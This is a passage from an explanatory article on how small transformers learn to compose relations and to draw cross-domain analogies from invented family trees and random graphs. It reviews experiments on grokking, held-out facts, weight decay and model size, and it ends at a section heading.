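# Compositional and analogical generalisation in transformers trained on relational data

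## What do composition and analogy mean for a model that learns facts?

Compositional and analogical generalisation are two ways a neural network can answer questions about facts missing from its training data. In composition, the network chains two relations. For example, it combines "Cara's father is Ben" and "Ben's mother is Ann" to infer that Ann is Cara's grandmother. In analogy, it applies knowledge of one thing to another, for instance by finding the person who holds the same place in a different family. Researchers study both abilities in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They often use small invented worlds, because it is hard to know which facts were missing from the training data of a model trained on much of the internet. Psychologists have had theories of analogy for decades, but a controlled comparison with composition is more recent. In *Emergent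 Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one small transformer on both and found that it learned composition first and analogy later, if at all.

### Two families with the same tree

An atomic fact is a triple (a, r, b), meaning that entity a stands in relation r to entity b. A domain is a set of entities and the relations among them. Here are two domains of four people each.

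| Ann's family | Aylin's family |
|---|---|
| (Cara, has-father, Ben) | (Ceren, has-father, Burak) |
| (Cara, has-mother, Dora) | (Ceren, has-mother, Derya) |
| (Ben, has-mother, Ann) | (Burak, has-mother, Aylin) |
| (Ben, has-wife, Dora) | (Burak, has-wife, Derya) |
| (Dora, has-husband, Ben) | (Derya, has-husband, Burak) |
| (Ann, has-son, Ben) | (Aylin, has-son, Burak) |

The matching initials are there to help the reader. The model receives each name as a single arbitrary token, with no letters in it, so to the model "Cara" and "Ceren" are no more alike than "Cara" and "Burak". Only the relation words occur in both families.

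A composed fact (a, r1, r2, c) follows from two atomic facts, (a, r1, b) and (b, r2, c). For example, to complete (Cara, has-father, has-mother, Ann), the model receives the tokens Cara, has-father and has-mother and must output Ann. Cara's father, Ben, is the bridge entity, who links the two atomic facts but is not named in the query. The training data contain all twelve atomic facts and some other composed facts, such as (Cara, has-father, has-wife, Dora) and (Dora, has-husband, has-mother, Ann), but not the one under test. The composed fact must be true if the atomic facts are true.

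Cross-domain analogy means finding the entity that plays the same relational role in a second domain with the same structure. To test for it, the experimenter adds a special token, *f*, and a new kind of triple, the correspondence fact. For example, (Ann, *f*, Aylin) means that Aylin is Ann's counterpart. (Minegishi and colleagues call *f* a functor, after the structure-preserving maps of category theory, and call the domains categories.) Suppose the training data contain the twelve atomic facts plus the counterparts of Ann and Ben. Given the query Dora, *f*, the model must output Derya, although no training sequence contains both names. Ceren is also still unmatched, but the relations identify Derya as the answer, because Dora's husband is Ben, Derya's husband is Burak, and the training data pair Ben with Burak.

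The word "analogy" also has another use in this literature, which is better called attribute transfer. Two entities share one property, so a further property of one gets ascribed to the other. Add three facts to the families: (Ben, works-at, harbour), (Derya, works-at, harbour) and (Derya, belongs-to, dockers' union). The query is Ben, belongs-to, and the expected output is the dockers' union. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, study this pattern under the name of analogical reasoning. In their example a pika and a finch both have feathers, the pika is a bird, and the model should conclude that the finch is a bird. (Real pikas are small furry mammals. It makes no difference to the experiment, which counts how often the model carries the property over and ignores whether the conclusion is true.)

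### Why the two senses of analogy must stay apart

The two senses can group entities differently, since the harbour example pairs Ben with Derya and the family trees pair Ben with Burak. They also give a learning algorithm very different evidence of similarity. In attribute transfer, "harbour" is the correct answer for both Ben and Derya, which is a direct reason for training to give them similar internal vectors. Dora and Derya share no such answer. The correct answer after "has-husband" is Ben for one and Burak for the other, so Dora and Derya look alike only once Ben and Burak count as alike. That similarity seems harder to learn.

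The distinction between properties and relations is also the basis of the best-known psychological theory of analogy. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) asked why "an electric battery is like a reservoir" is a good comparison when the two can differ in size, shape, colour and substance. The comparison works because both store potential energy and release it to drive something else. Counting common features works tolerably well for ordinary similarity but gives the wrong result here, because shared properties, such as the cylindrical shape that batteries and reservoirs tend to have, are irrelevant to the analogy.

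Gentner's solution distinguishes predicates by their number of arguments. An attribute has one, as in YELLOW(sun), while a relation has two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). An analogy pairs the objects of a familiar domain, the base, with those of a new one, the target, discarding attributes and keeping relations where possible. "The atom is like the solar system" therefore implies that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Among relations, MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet) carries over to the atom but HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet) does not. Gentner explains this by the principle of systematicity, people's preference for relations that belong to a larger connected system. The same equations relate mass to attraction and orbital motion, but they don't include temperature.

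The theory calls a comparison literal similarity if both attributes and relations match, as between our solar system and another one, and mere appearance if only attributes match, as in "a sunflower looks like the sun". The two families are about as pure a case of analogy as one could build, since the names carry no attributes. Ben and Derya at the harbour are closer to mere appearance, even though the triple notation makes "works-at" look like a relation. Xu and colleagues argue that their definition is consistent with structure-mapping, because the properties that two entities share could form a relational skeleton. The definition does allow that, but in the data for their main analysis each pair of entities shares a single attribute, so their results are evidence about attribute transfer. A transformer could do well on attribute transfer and still be unable to find Dora's counterpart.

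The test with *f* departs from Gentner's 1983 theory in requiring the transformer to produce the pairing of objects. The theory assumes, for simplicity, that a hearer starts with this pairing and uses it to project further relations onto the target.

People are not especially good at relational matching from memory. Gentner's encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025) describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue a case by comparison and could draw on popular films they had seen. 70% used the film when the case resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the surface similarity was low.

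### From a triple to a prediction

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Describing the two families, without the harbour, takes fourteen tokens: eight names, five relations and *f*. The model stores an input embedding for each token, which is a vector of *d* numbers that training adjusts. The query "Cara, has-father" so becomes two vectors, one per position.

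Each vector is the start of a residual stream, a running sum to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

Attention moves information between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, an attention head at position $i$ gives a weight to that position and to every earlier position $j$,

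$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the current vector at position $i$ and $d_h$ is the size of the head. The head then adds $\sum_j a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$ to the stream at $i$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ governs how much each position counts, and $W_{OV}$ governs what it contributes. In this way the position of "has-father", where the model must make its prediction, can receive information about Cara. After attention comes a feedforward block, which puts the vector at each position separately through a layer of non-linear units and adds the result to the stream. Attention and feedforward block together make one layer, and models differ in how many they stack.

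At the last position the model compares the final vector $x$ with an output vector $u_v$ for every token $v$. These output vectors are the columns of the unembedding matrix. The dot product $z_v = x \cdot u_v$ is the token's logit, its raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

Because the residual stream is a sum, a very small model might store (Cara, has-father, Ben) by adding two contributions to the logits. Attention to Cara raises the logits of her parents, Ben and Dora. The embedding of "has-father" raises the logits of the fathers, Ben and Burak. Ben gets both contributions, so his logit is the highest. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer without feedforward blocks is an ensemble of such associations, some from the current token to the next and some that also involve one earlier token.

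Every entity has two vectors, an input embedding for when it appears in a query and an output vector for when it is the answer. Nothing in the architecture described so far makes them match, and Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting the unembedding to be the inverse of the embedding. This matters for composition because Ben is the answer to the first step and has to serve as the input to the second.

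The training signal is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_v$ for the correct token $v$. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the fourteen tokens has a loss of $\ln 14 \approx 2.64$. If it gives Ben a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Gradient descent changes all the vectors and matrices in small steps that lower the loss. Minegishi and colleagues apply the loss only to the last token of each sequence, which is sensible because nothing about Cara makes "has-father" a more likely continuation than "has-mother". As a side effect, (Cara, has-father, Ben) trains Cara's name only as part of a question and Ben's name only as an answer.

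### Weights, prompts and held-out facts

All the facts in this set-up are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the query contains none of them. With a full language model, one can instead paste the facts of both families into the prompt and ask about them there. Xu and colleagues use the common terms out-of-context reasoning (from the weights) and in-context reasoning (from the prompt).

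A language model can generalise much better from facts in its prompt than from the same facts in its weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, supplied either in the prompt or by fine-tuning, which writes them into the weights by further training. One dataset described fictional celebrities, with the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was close to perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, because it always chose names it had already learnt to produce as answers. The gap was smaller on a richer dataset, a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense words for all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Fine-tuning alone reached above-chance accuracy on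 reversed facts, perhaps because the answers could also be inferred from other statements in the data, but putting the data in the prompt still worked better overall. A language model's skill at analogies in the prompt is therefore not evidence that it can draw them between facts in its weights.

When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, irrelevant text can shift the balance between the two. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of 31 models, reports an experiment in which questions about capital cities followed a conflicting statement, with or without 128 tokens of irrelevant biology text in between. The biology text raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 63.8 percentage points in Pythia 2.8B and lowered it by 38.8 points in Ministral-3 Base 3B.

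A held-out fact is one that the experimenter leaves out of the training data and tests the model on, although the training data contain the information needed to infer it. Without held-out facts, a model could score perfectly just by memorising the training facts. A test is in distribution if its facts come from the same process as the training facts, for example if the experimenter sets aside a random tenth of the facts for testing. It is out of distribution if its facts differ systematically from the training facts.

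The line between in distribution and out of distribution is partly a matter of taste, and researchers draw it differently. Minegishi and colleagues label their held-out composed facts out of distribution because those combinations never appeared in training. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, count such a fact as in distribution if its atomic facts come from the pool used to build the composed training examples. They reserve "out of distribution" for atomic facts that training never used in any composition. The query about Cara's grandmother is therefore out of distribution by Minegishi and colleagues' definition but in distribution by Wang, Yue and colleagues'.

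### Family trees before transformers

The two-family set-up comes from Hinton (1986). *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* describes two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Twelve relation words, from "father" to "niece", applied to both trees and yielded 104 facts. A plain layered network had an input unit for each person and each relation. It had to pass the person through a group of only six units and the relation through another six, combine them in a layer of twelve, and then, after another layer of six, switch on the unit for each correct relative (a person can have two aunts, for example). Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, from different random starting weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

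The six units for people are more informative than the score. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality. Of these, one coded a person's generation and another the branch of the family, although the inputs labelled neither. As a result, an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar vectors, which later work calls alignment. This similarity also affected the test answers, where the network had a slight tendency to activate the corresponding person in the wrong family as well.

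Eight test answers are weak evidence, though, and they don't test *f* directly, because each question asked for a relative within one family rather than a counterpart in the other. Hinton's test also can't show whether a correct answer came by analogy from the other tree or by composition from the remaining facts about the same tree. Composition is possible because an aunt, for example, is a parent's sister or an uncle's wife.

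Gradient descent can find structure shared by two domains even when it doesn't have to. In *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017) trained a network on which letters "R" and "L" can follow (R goes after P or D, L after P or S), and on the same rules for the Greek equivalents, with no symbol common to the two alphabets. A purely linear network learns a separate solution for each alphabet and needs three hidden units. Adding a rectifier, which sets negative outputs to zero, makes a solution with two hidden units possible. The network found this solution in about 75% of runs, even though it had four hidden units available. It computed one pattern for both alphabets and pushed the outputs for the wrong alphabet to zero or below, so that they were zero after the rectifier.

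The order of learning explains this. Partway through training, the network has learnt that R requires Latin letters but not which ones, so it outputs 0.5 for both D and S when the correct values are 1 and 0. The squared error is 0.50. Suppose the weights then shift so that D rises to 0.6 and S falls to 0.4, but the shift also leaks errors of 0.1 into two of the Greek outputs. The total squared error falls to 0.34, so sharing reduces the error despite the leak. This also holds in the linear network, which shows a trace of the analogy for a while and then loses it as training removes the leak.

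Lampinen and colleagues then returned to Hinton's trees but gave each family its own relation words, as if "uncle" and "zio" were unrelated symbols. They trained 100 networks and looked for components of the learnt weights that treated counterparts alike. Every network had at least one. Many components, however, reflected a different pairing, in which one tree is flipped left to right and every man corresponds to a woman. The networks learnt this pairing about as often as the intended one, because the shape of the trees permits both and nothing in the training data showed which was intended. Relation words common to both families, as in Hinton's original and in the families of Ann and Aylin, rule out the flipped pairing, because it would turn "has-father" into "has-mother".

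## What happens when one small transformer is trained on both?

Hinton's family-tree test could not separate analogy from composition. Minegishi and colleagues test each with its own questions. They train one transformer on a single mixture of facts about two domains and track both abilities throughout training. Since both abilities are measured on the same weights, any difference between them has to come from the questions or from the facts that prepare the model to answer them.

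### Two copies of a random graph

The first domain is a complete directed graph, so every entity has an arrow to every other entity. Each arrow carries a relation label drawn at random from a fixed set, except that two arrows leaving the same entity must have different labels. Otherwise, a chain that reached that entity could continue to two different places, and the composed query would have no single answer.

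The second domain has the same number of entities, all of them new, and copies the labels arrow by arrow. If $\mathcal{F}$ maps each entity to its counterpart, then

$$r(\mathcal{F}(a), \mathcal{F}(b)) = r(a, b)$$

for every pair of different entities $a$ and $b$ in the first domain. Suppose the first domain contains (a1, r17, a2) and (a2, r5, a3). The second then contains (b1, r17, b2) and (b2, r5, b3). The correspondence facts run only from the first domain to the second, never back.

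In a family tree, "Dora's husband is Ben" implies "Ben's wife is Dora", but in this world the label on the arrow from a1 to a2 carries no information about the label on the arrow back. Within one domain, no atomic fact follows from the others. The only regularity among the atomic facts is that each one has a counterpart in the other domain.

By default there are 20 entities, ten in each domain, and 10,000 relation labels. The training data contains all the atomic facts, 90% of the composed facts and 90% of the correspondence facts. The counts below follow from the definitions, assuming that both domains supply composed facts and no chain returns to its starting entity.

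| Fact type | Token sequence | Total | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | entity, relation, entity | 180 | 0 |
| Composed | entity, relation, relation, entity | 1,440 | 144 |
| Correspondence | entity, *f*, counterpart | 10 | 1 |

Labels hardly ever repeat within a domain. Each domain has only 90 arrows, so more than 9,900 of the 10,000 labels never occur, and about 99% of those that do occur lead to a single entity in each domain. A label is in effect the name of one arrow. (This leaves a shortcut open, since the last label and the domain are nearly always enough to answer a composed query without finding the bridge entity.)

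By contrast, only nine of the about 1,500 training sequences (0.6%) are correspondence facts. The shared labels already determine who corresponds to whom, as the relation words did for the two families, so the model only has to learn from these nine examples that *f* means "counterpart".

The default model is a small GPT-2-style transformer with one layer, one attention head, vectors of 128 numbers and a feedforward block of 512 units. It uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their position. This lets the model distinguish the first relation in a query from the second. The layer has about 200,000 weights. The input vectors for the 10,021 tokens (20 entities, 10,000 labels and *f*) add another 1.28 million, nearly all for labels that never occur.

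Training uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately. It runs for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, at a constant learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The main text gives a batch size of 32 sequences per step and the appendix gives 64, so a full run would take about 4,700 or 2,400 steps, respectively. The reported results are averages over three runs that differ only in their random seed.

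### Fitting, then composition, then analogy

Minegishi and colleagues illustrate the order of learning with a smaller world of 10 entities. Accuracy rises first on the training facts, then on the held-out composed facts, and last on the held-out correspondence facts.

The first two stages lie close together. Composition follows the training curve in every setting, and with many entities or labels the gap between them disappears. Memorising is then so slow that the model can already compose correctly with whatever it has memorised. Composition in this task therefore doesn't look like grokking, the term for generalisation that appears long after a model has fitted its training data. (In the experiments of Wang, Yue and colleagues, which have a different design, it does.)

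The model begins to generalise by analogy only after it has succeeded at composition, and the delay grows with the number of entities. In one setting, it learns to generalise by analogy but later loses the ability.

At the second stage, the model can answer questions about the atomic facts of both domains but can't yet name the held-out counterpart. So storing both copies of a structure doesn't automatically let the model match them.

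That reading assumes that the model has learnt the nine correspondence facts in its training data by then. If the training curve pools all three fact types, it can't confirm this, because a model could reach 99.4% training accuracy without learning any of the nine. Part of the delay before analogy might then be a delay in learning what *f* means. A separate curve for the nine training correspondences would show whether the model has learnt them but fails to generalise, or hasn't learnt them yet.

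The special token *f*, which stands for "counterpart", makes the late ability easier to acquire but is not essential. This matters because most analogies outside the laboratory have no such token. In one variant, Minegishi and colleagues drop *f* and give the model three entities from the first domain followed by two of their counterparts from the second. The model can still learn to supply the third counterpart, but its accuracy tends to level off lower than with *f*.

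### Weight decay, batch size and learning rate

The experimenters then changed the training settings one at a time. Weight decay produced the clearest contrast. In its textbook form, it adds a penalty on large weights to the average loss over the $N$ training sequences:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on sequence $i$, $w$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The default is $\lambda = 0$, so analogy can emerge with no penalty at all. At 0.01 and 0.1 it emerges earlier. At 1.0 it never appears, while composition still succeeds.

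Research on grokking offers a standard explanation for why moderate weight decay helps. Memorising each fact separately tends to require larger weights than using a general rule, so penalising large weights pushes training towards the rule. Minegishi and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain analogy, because the strongest penalty should then have worked at least as well as the weaker ones. They suggest that analogy may need a more structured internal representation than shrinking the weights can produce.

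The argument is reasonable, but the failure at 1.0 has a duller possible explanation. Training settles where the pull of the data on each weight balances the penalty:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial w} = \lambda w.$$

If only a few sequences affect a weight, the left side is small, and a large $\lambda$ forces the weight close to zero. This applies to the input vector for *f*, which occurs in nine training sequences, whereas a typical relation label occurs in about 31 across both domains. A penalty that leaves the relation vectors usable might therefore shrink the vector for *f* too much. This roughly threefold difference may not account for the whole effect, but the contrast at 1.0 could partly reflect how rarely correspondence facts appear in training. Repeating those nine facts more often in the training data would be a simple check.

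Larger batches generally speed up analogy, partly because a model with a larger batch has seen more examples by any given step. The rarity of correspondence facts may also matter. With 32 sequences per batch, only about one batch in six contains one, so most updates train the shared weights only on atomic and composed facts. A larger batch would include the signal from *f* more regularly. Nobody has tested this explanation.

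Minegishi and colleagues also count the learning rate among the settings that play a critical role in whether the model acquires analogy. It mattered most clearly in the experiments on model size, where it changed the conclusion.

### Width and depth

Composition improves steadily with size, and wider models reach high accuracy earlier. But models with vectors of 64 numbers almost never succeed at analogy, those with 128 or 256 are more likely to, and at 512 it becomes harder again.

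The failure at 64 dimensions is more plausibly due to too little training time than too little room, since 64 dimensions can hold twenty entity vectors all at right angles to one another. Narrower models learn composition more slowly. If the same holds for analogy, which is learned last in any case, a run of fixed length may end too soon, and the finding that the model almost never succeeds may not hold for longer runs.

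With the learning rate fixed at $10^{-4}$, models deeper than the one-layer default could underperform on analogy. Minegishi and colleagues found that suitable learning rates restored high accuracy, so they warn against reading the original result as a limit of the architecture.

The paper also compares the entity vectors of a one-layer and a four-layer model, and finds the two domains clearly aligned only in the one-layer model. Its explanation is that more parameters allow more ways to fit the training facts, including ways that don't align corresponding entities. This fits the success of the learning-rate sweep, because the learning rate affects which solution training reaches. If the explanation is right, we learn something about how to train a deep model but little about what it can represent.

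The same doubt applies to the result at width 512. The main scaling experiments used one learning rate for every size, and the learning-rate sweep that improved the deeper models did not cover width. With Adam and the usual initialisation, the best learning rate tends to fall as a network gets wider, so $10^{-4}$ could suit a width of 128 but be too high for 512. Until someone tunes the learning rate for each width, the decline at 512 is weak evidence that increasing model size itself harms analogical generalisation.

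Chance is also a problem, because three seeds are very few for an ability that a run may acquire or miss entirely. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this kind of all-or-nothing variation in language models, using multiple-choice questions, grammatical generalisation and synthetic tasks with longer inputs than in training. They found that results across seeds can fall into two separate groups. As models grow, the share of runs in the successful group changes gradually, but a single seed can seem to show a sudden breakthrough at a particular size. The split can begin at sizes well below the one at which most runs succeed. It also persists when the measure is a continuous loss, so it isn't just a product of scoring answers as right or wrong.

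If half of all runs at some width would learn analogy, three seeds will all fail one time in eight. Three failures out of three are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. So even if every run fails at one width and every run succeeds at another, the ranges of plausible success rates overlap. At the default size, each run has only one held-out correspondence fact, so the average accuracy can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A curve that climbs in steps may just be the average of three runs that each improved abruptly at a different time.

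The evidence that analogy comes later than composition is much stronger than the evidence for the shape of the width curve, including the claim that a width of 256 is better than 512. Minegishi and colleagues found this order across the data settings they tried, which is hard to attribute to a few unlucky seeds.

### From different sensitivities to different mechanisms

Minegishi and colleagues conclude from the sweeps that analogy relies on a qualitatively different mechanism from composition. Strong weight decay prevents only one of the two abilities, and increasing model size reliably helps only one. They also varied the share of held-out facts and found that withholding composed facts has little effect on analogy, and that withholding analogical facts has little effect on composition. If the two abilities used the same mechanism, one would expect more of these changes to affect both.

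However, analogy could be more sensitive than composition to weight decay and model size even if both use the same mechanism. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when a patient can no longer do one task but can still do another. The lost task may depend on a separate part of the brain, or it may just be harder and so more easily disrupted by any damage. To separate these explanations, they look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. The sweeps over weight decay and model size provide no such case. Whenever only one ability fails, it is analogy, as would happen if both abilities used the same mechanism and analogy demanded more of it.

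The experiments on held-out facts come closer to the opposite pattern, because withholding more composed facts delays composition but has little effect on analogy. However, this removes training examples of composition while keeping all the atomic facts, which both abilities need. The result shows that training on composed facts does little to help the model find counterparts. This is some evidence that the two abilities use separate mechanisms, although they could still share whatever the model learns from the atomic facts.

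The composition results may also reflect a ceiling effect. If the task is easy enough for the model to succeed at nearly every setting, any weakness at large widths or under strong weight decay would stay hidden. A harder composition task, such as one with chains of three or four relations, might be as sensitive to weight decay as analogy is.

For these reasons, the case for a distinct mechanism depends more on what Minegishi and colleagues measured inside the trained model, where the vectors of counterparts move closer together before analogy succeeds. Further experiments could still make the behavioural evidence much stronger, and they would take little compute because each run uses about 1,500 short sequences and a one-layer network. Running dozens of seeds per setting would allow an estimated success rate to replace "more likely to acquire". If analogy still lagged when the learning rate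 was tuned for every width and correspondence facts were as frequent as composed ones, neither poor tuning nor rarity could explain the delay.

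## When does composition reach facts that were never combined in training?

In the side-by-side experiment, composition came early and rarely failed. But when Wang and colleagues trained a larger transformer for two million steps, it never learned to compose certain facts. That was over a hundred times as long as it needed to fit its training data. The two results are compatible because the experimenters held out different things from training.

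### Two ways to hold out a composed fact

The query for Cara's grandmother, (Cara, has-father, has-mother), combines the atomic facts that Ben is Cara's father and that Ann is Ben's mother. The first also appears in the training fact (Cara, has-father, has-wife, Dora) and the second in (Dora, has-husband, has-mother, Ann), but the two are never paired in training. The query therefore tests an unseen combination, a held-out composed fact whose atomic facts appear in other composed facts during training.

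If we now remove every composed fact about Aylin's family but keep its six atomic facts, the model can still learn that Ceren's father is Burak and that Burak's mother is Aylin. Ann's family still provides examples of chaining, but no training chain involves Ceren or Burak. This makes (Burak, has-mother, Aylin) an unused fact, meaning one that the model learns only in isolation. A person who could name Cara's grandmother would find Ceren's no harder, but a standard transformer can have near-perfect accuracy on questions like the first and zero accuracy on questions like the second.

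Minegishi and colleagues tested unseen combinations of facts. In their default world, each atomic fact can be the second step of eight chains, and about seven of those remain in training when 10% of all chains are withheld at random. Wang and colleagues use "out of distribution" only for facts that appear in no training chain, so the claim that composition generalises out of distribution is true in Minegishi's terms but false in Wang's.

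The analogy test in the side-by-side experiment was stricter than the composition test. The model had to name Dora's counterpart, although Dora had appeared in atomic facts but never together with *f*. Her case is more like an unused fact than an unseen combination, so the experiment compared analogy with the easier kind of composition.

### Near-perfect on one test, zero on the other

Wang and colleagues ran both composition tests on the same model. Their dataset has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 atomic facts, each with a different relation, which makes 40,000 atomic facts and about 800,000 two-step chains. The model trains on every atomic fact, but none of the composed training facts are built from a randomly chosen 5% of them. About 722,000 chains use only the other 38,000 atomic facts. The model trains on a random portion of these chains, and some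 of the rest test unseen combinations. The stricter test uses the roughly 2,000 chains in which both facts come from the excluded 5%.

The model had eight layers and vectors of 768 numbers. With 7.2 composed training facts for each usable atomic fact, it fitted over 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen combinations had not exceeded 9.2% by then, and approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, a clear case of grokking. On unused facts, accuracy stayed at zero.

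The ratio of composed to atomic facts determined how long the delay lasted. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. The maximum ratio is about 19, so this training data contained nearly every permitted chain. At a fixed ratio, adding entities did not change the delay, measured in passes through the data. Earlier explanations of grokking had proposed a critical amount of data, but Wang and colleagues argue that the mix of data matters instead. Changing the mix, adding data or using a larger model did not help with atomic facts that were never used in a composed training example.

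### Two lookups in different layers

Wang and colleagues used two methods to study how the model composes facts. The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final one, multiplying it by the output vectors to see which token it would predict. Causal tracing replaces such a vector with the corresponding one from a slightly different query. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the original vector.

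For Cara's grandmother, the circuit they found would work like this:

1. In the lower layers, up to layer 5, the model combines "Cara" and "has-father" and writes Ben into the residual stream at the position of "has-father".
2. At the position of "has-mother", the lower layers merely keep that relation available.
3. In the upper layers, attention brings Ben to the last position, where the model looks up Ben's mother and outputs Ann.

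Step 1 works before grokking begins. But at that stage, replacing the vector that represents Ben barely affects the answer, so the model has probably memorised most composed facts whole. The vector's influence grows during grokking, which suggests that the model learns the second lookup during this period.

This change reduces the number of facts the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising requires storing 40,000 atomic and 273,600 composed facts. The two-step circuit needs only the 40,000 atomic facts in the lower layers and a second copy of at most 38,000 of them in the upper layers. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and Wang and colleagues found that increasing weight decay speeds up grokking.

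The second copy also explains why unused facts are inaccessible. The upper layers have their own weights, and they store Ben's mother only because training chains required a lookup there. No training chain requires them to store Burak's mother. The lower layers store her and can answer the plain query "Burak, has-mother". But in a query about Ceren's grandmother, Burak appears only at the end of the lower layers, too late for another lookup in them. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the first step succeeds for unused facts and that the correct bridge entity is present in layer 5.

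Minegishi and colleagues' default model can't contain this circuit, because its single layer can't do a second lookup after the first. It also composes without a delay, even though its data have the same ratio of 7.2 by the counts given earlier. Both observations suggest that it uses a shortcut, perhaps the one through the last label and the domain. For true chaining, Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) that the number of layers a model needs grows linearly with the number of steps, while the amount of training data it needs grows exponentially.

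For some kinds of reasoning, such as comparison, transformers can use facts that were never combined in training. Wang and colleagues also trained transformers to compare entities. Each of 1,000 entities had a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and the model had to decide, for example, which of two entities was younger. One in ten of these atomic facts was never used in a training comparison, but the model still learned to compare entities using them, again through grokking. Neither age depends on the other, so the lower layers can look up both in parallel and the upper layers only have to compare them. Training on the atomic facts already stores them in the lower layers, so the model doesn't need a second copy in the upper layers.

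Arithmetic offers a similar case. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers given either directly or through variables, as in "b = 17, b + 14". The same feedforward block does the addition in both cases. The model scored 99.6% on sums with variables in positions where they had never appeared during training.

### The second step is the obstacle

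Wang and colleagues' stricter test used chains of two unused facts, so it could not show which fact caused the failure. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added chains that combine a used fact with an unused one. Its eight-layer model first memorised the training data, then learned unseen combinations, and later learned to handle chains whose first fact was unused. It never learned to handle chains whose second fact was unused.

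They then removed certain facts from the second position of every training chain while leaving them in the first. The model failed on queries that needed one of these facts as the second step, and did as well as before on the others. So training must have used a fact in the same position in which the query needs it. For example, if (Ben, has-mother, Ann) appears only as the first step of training chains, the model can't use it as the second step to name Cara's grandmother.

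The first step is easier because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "has-father" is the same whether the query stops there or continues with "has-mother". Training on the atomic fact (Cara, has-father, Ben) therefore shapes the vector that the composed query will use. The second step has no similar advantage, because Ben is an input token in the atomic query about his mother but a vector the model has computed in the composed query.

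Even when the unused fact is in the first step, representing the correct bridge entity isn't enough for the model to answer correctly. When the model had learned unseen combinations but couldn't yet handle an unused first step, the logit lens already recovered the right bridge entity from 81% of unused first steps. Vectors for the same bridge entity then gradually came to point in similar directions across queries, and those from unused facts joined this cluster as accuracy on them rose. This happened when 80% of the atomic facts were in use but not when 50% or 30% were.

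Ye and colleagues call the success on unused first steps illusory because it depends on alignment with used facts, not on a rule the model applies to everything. That seems too harsh, since the answers are correct and shared vectors are a reasonable way for a network to implement a rule. But the ability is fragile, because it depends on the share of used facts.

### What substitution can and cannot reach

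*The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) predicts these failures from the training data alone, without looking inside the network. It calls two fragments of a query functionally $k$-equivalent if the training data contain at least $k$ pairs of queries that differ only in these fragments, and both queries in every such pair have the same answer. The coverage of the training data is the set of all queries reachable from a training query by swapping equivalent fragments. If a model generalises only through such swaps, the training data do not constrain its answers outside the coverage.

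For example, "Cara, has-father" and "Dora, has-husband" both lead to Ben. Suppose the training data include (Cara, has-father, has-wife, Dora) and (Dora, has-husband, has-wife, Dora). These two chains differ only in the opening fragment and have the same answer, so the fragments are equivalent with $k = 1$. If the training data also include (Dora, has-husband, has-mother, Ann), replacing "Dora, has-husband" with "Cara, has-father" gives (Cara, has-father, has-mother, Ann), which identifies Ann as Cara's grandmother.

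Chang and colleagues tested this on random lookup tables over 50 tokens, with 10,000 training examples. Models generalised much sooner to queries with more evidence for the necessary swaps (a higher $k$). Accuracy on queries outside the coverage stayed at chance (2%). The effect of $k$ is better evidence for the principle than this failure, because the queries outside the coverage required a random table entry that never occurred in training in any form, which no learner could predict better than chance. They also found that the data needed for two-step composition grows at least with the square of the number of tokens, and that making the model 20 times larger did not reduce this requirement.

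Their training data contain no separate atomic facts, but one can add them as chains with a blank second relation. "Cara, has-father, blank" and "Dora, has-husband, blank" both give Ben, so the two openings are equivalent even if Cara's father never appears in a longer chain. The coverage therefore includes first steps never used in longer training chains, but not second steps never used in them. If no training chain goes through Ben to his mother, there is no chain in which to swap one opening for the other. Ye and colleagues observed this asymmetry.

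### Training atomic facts in the second position

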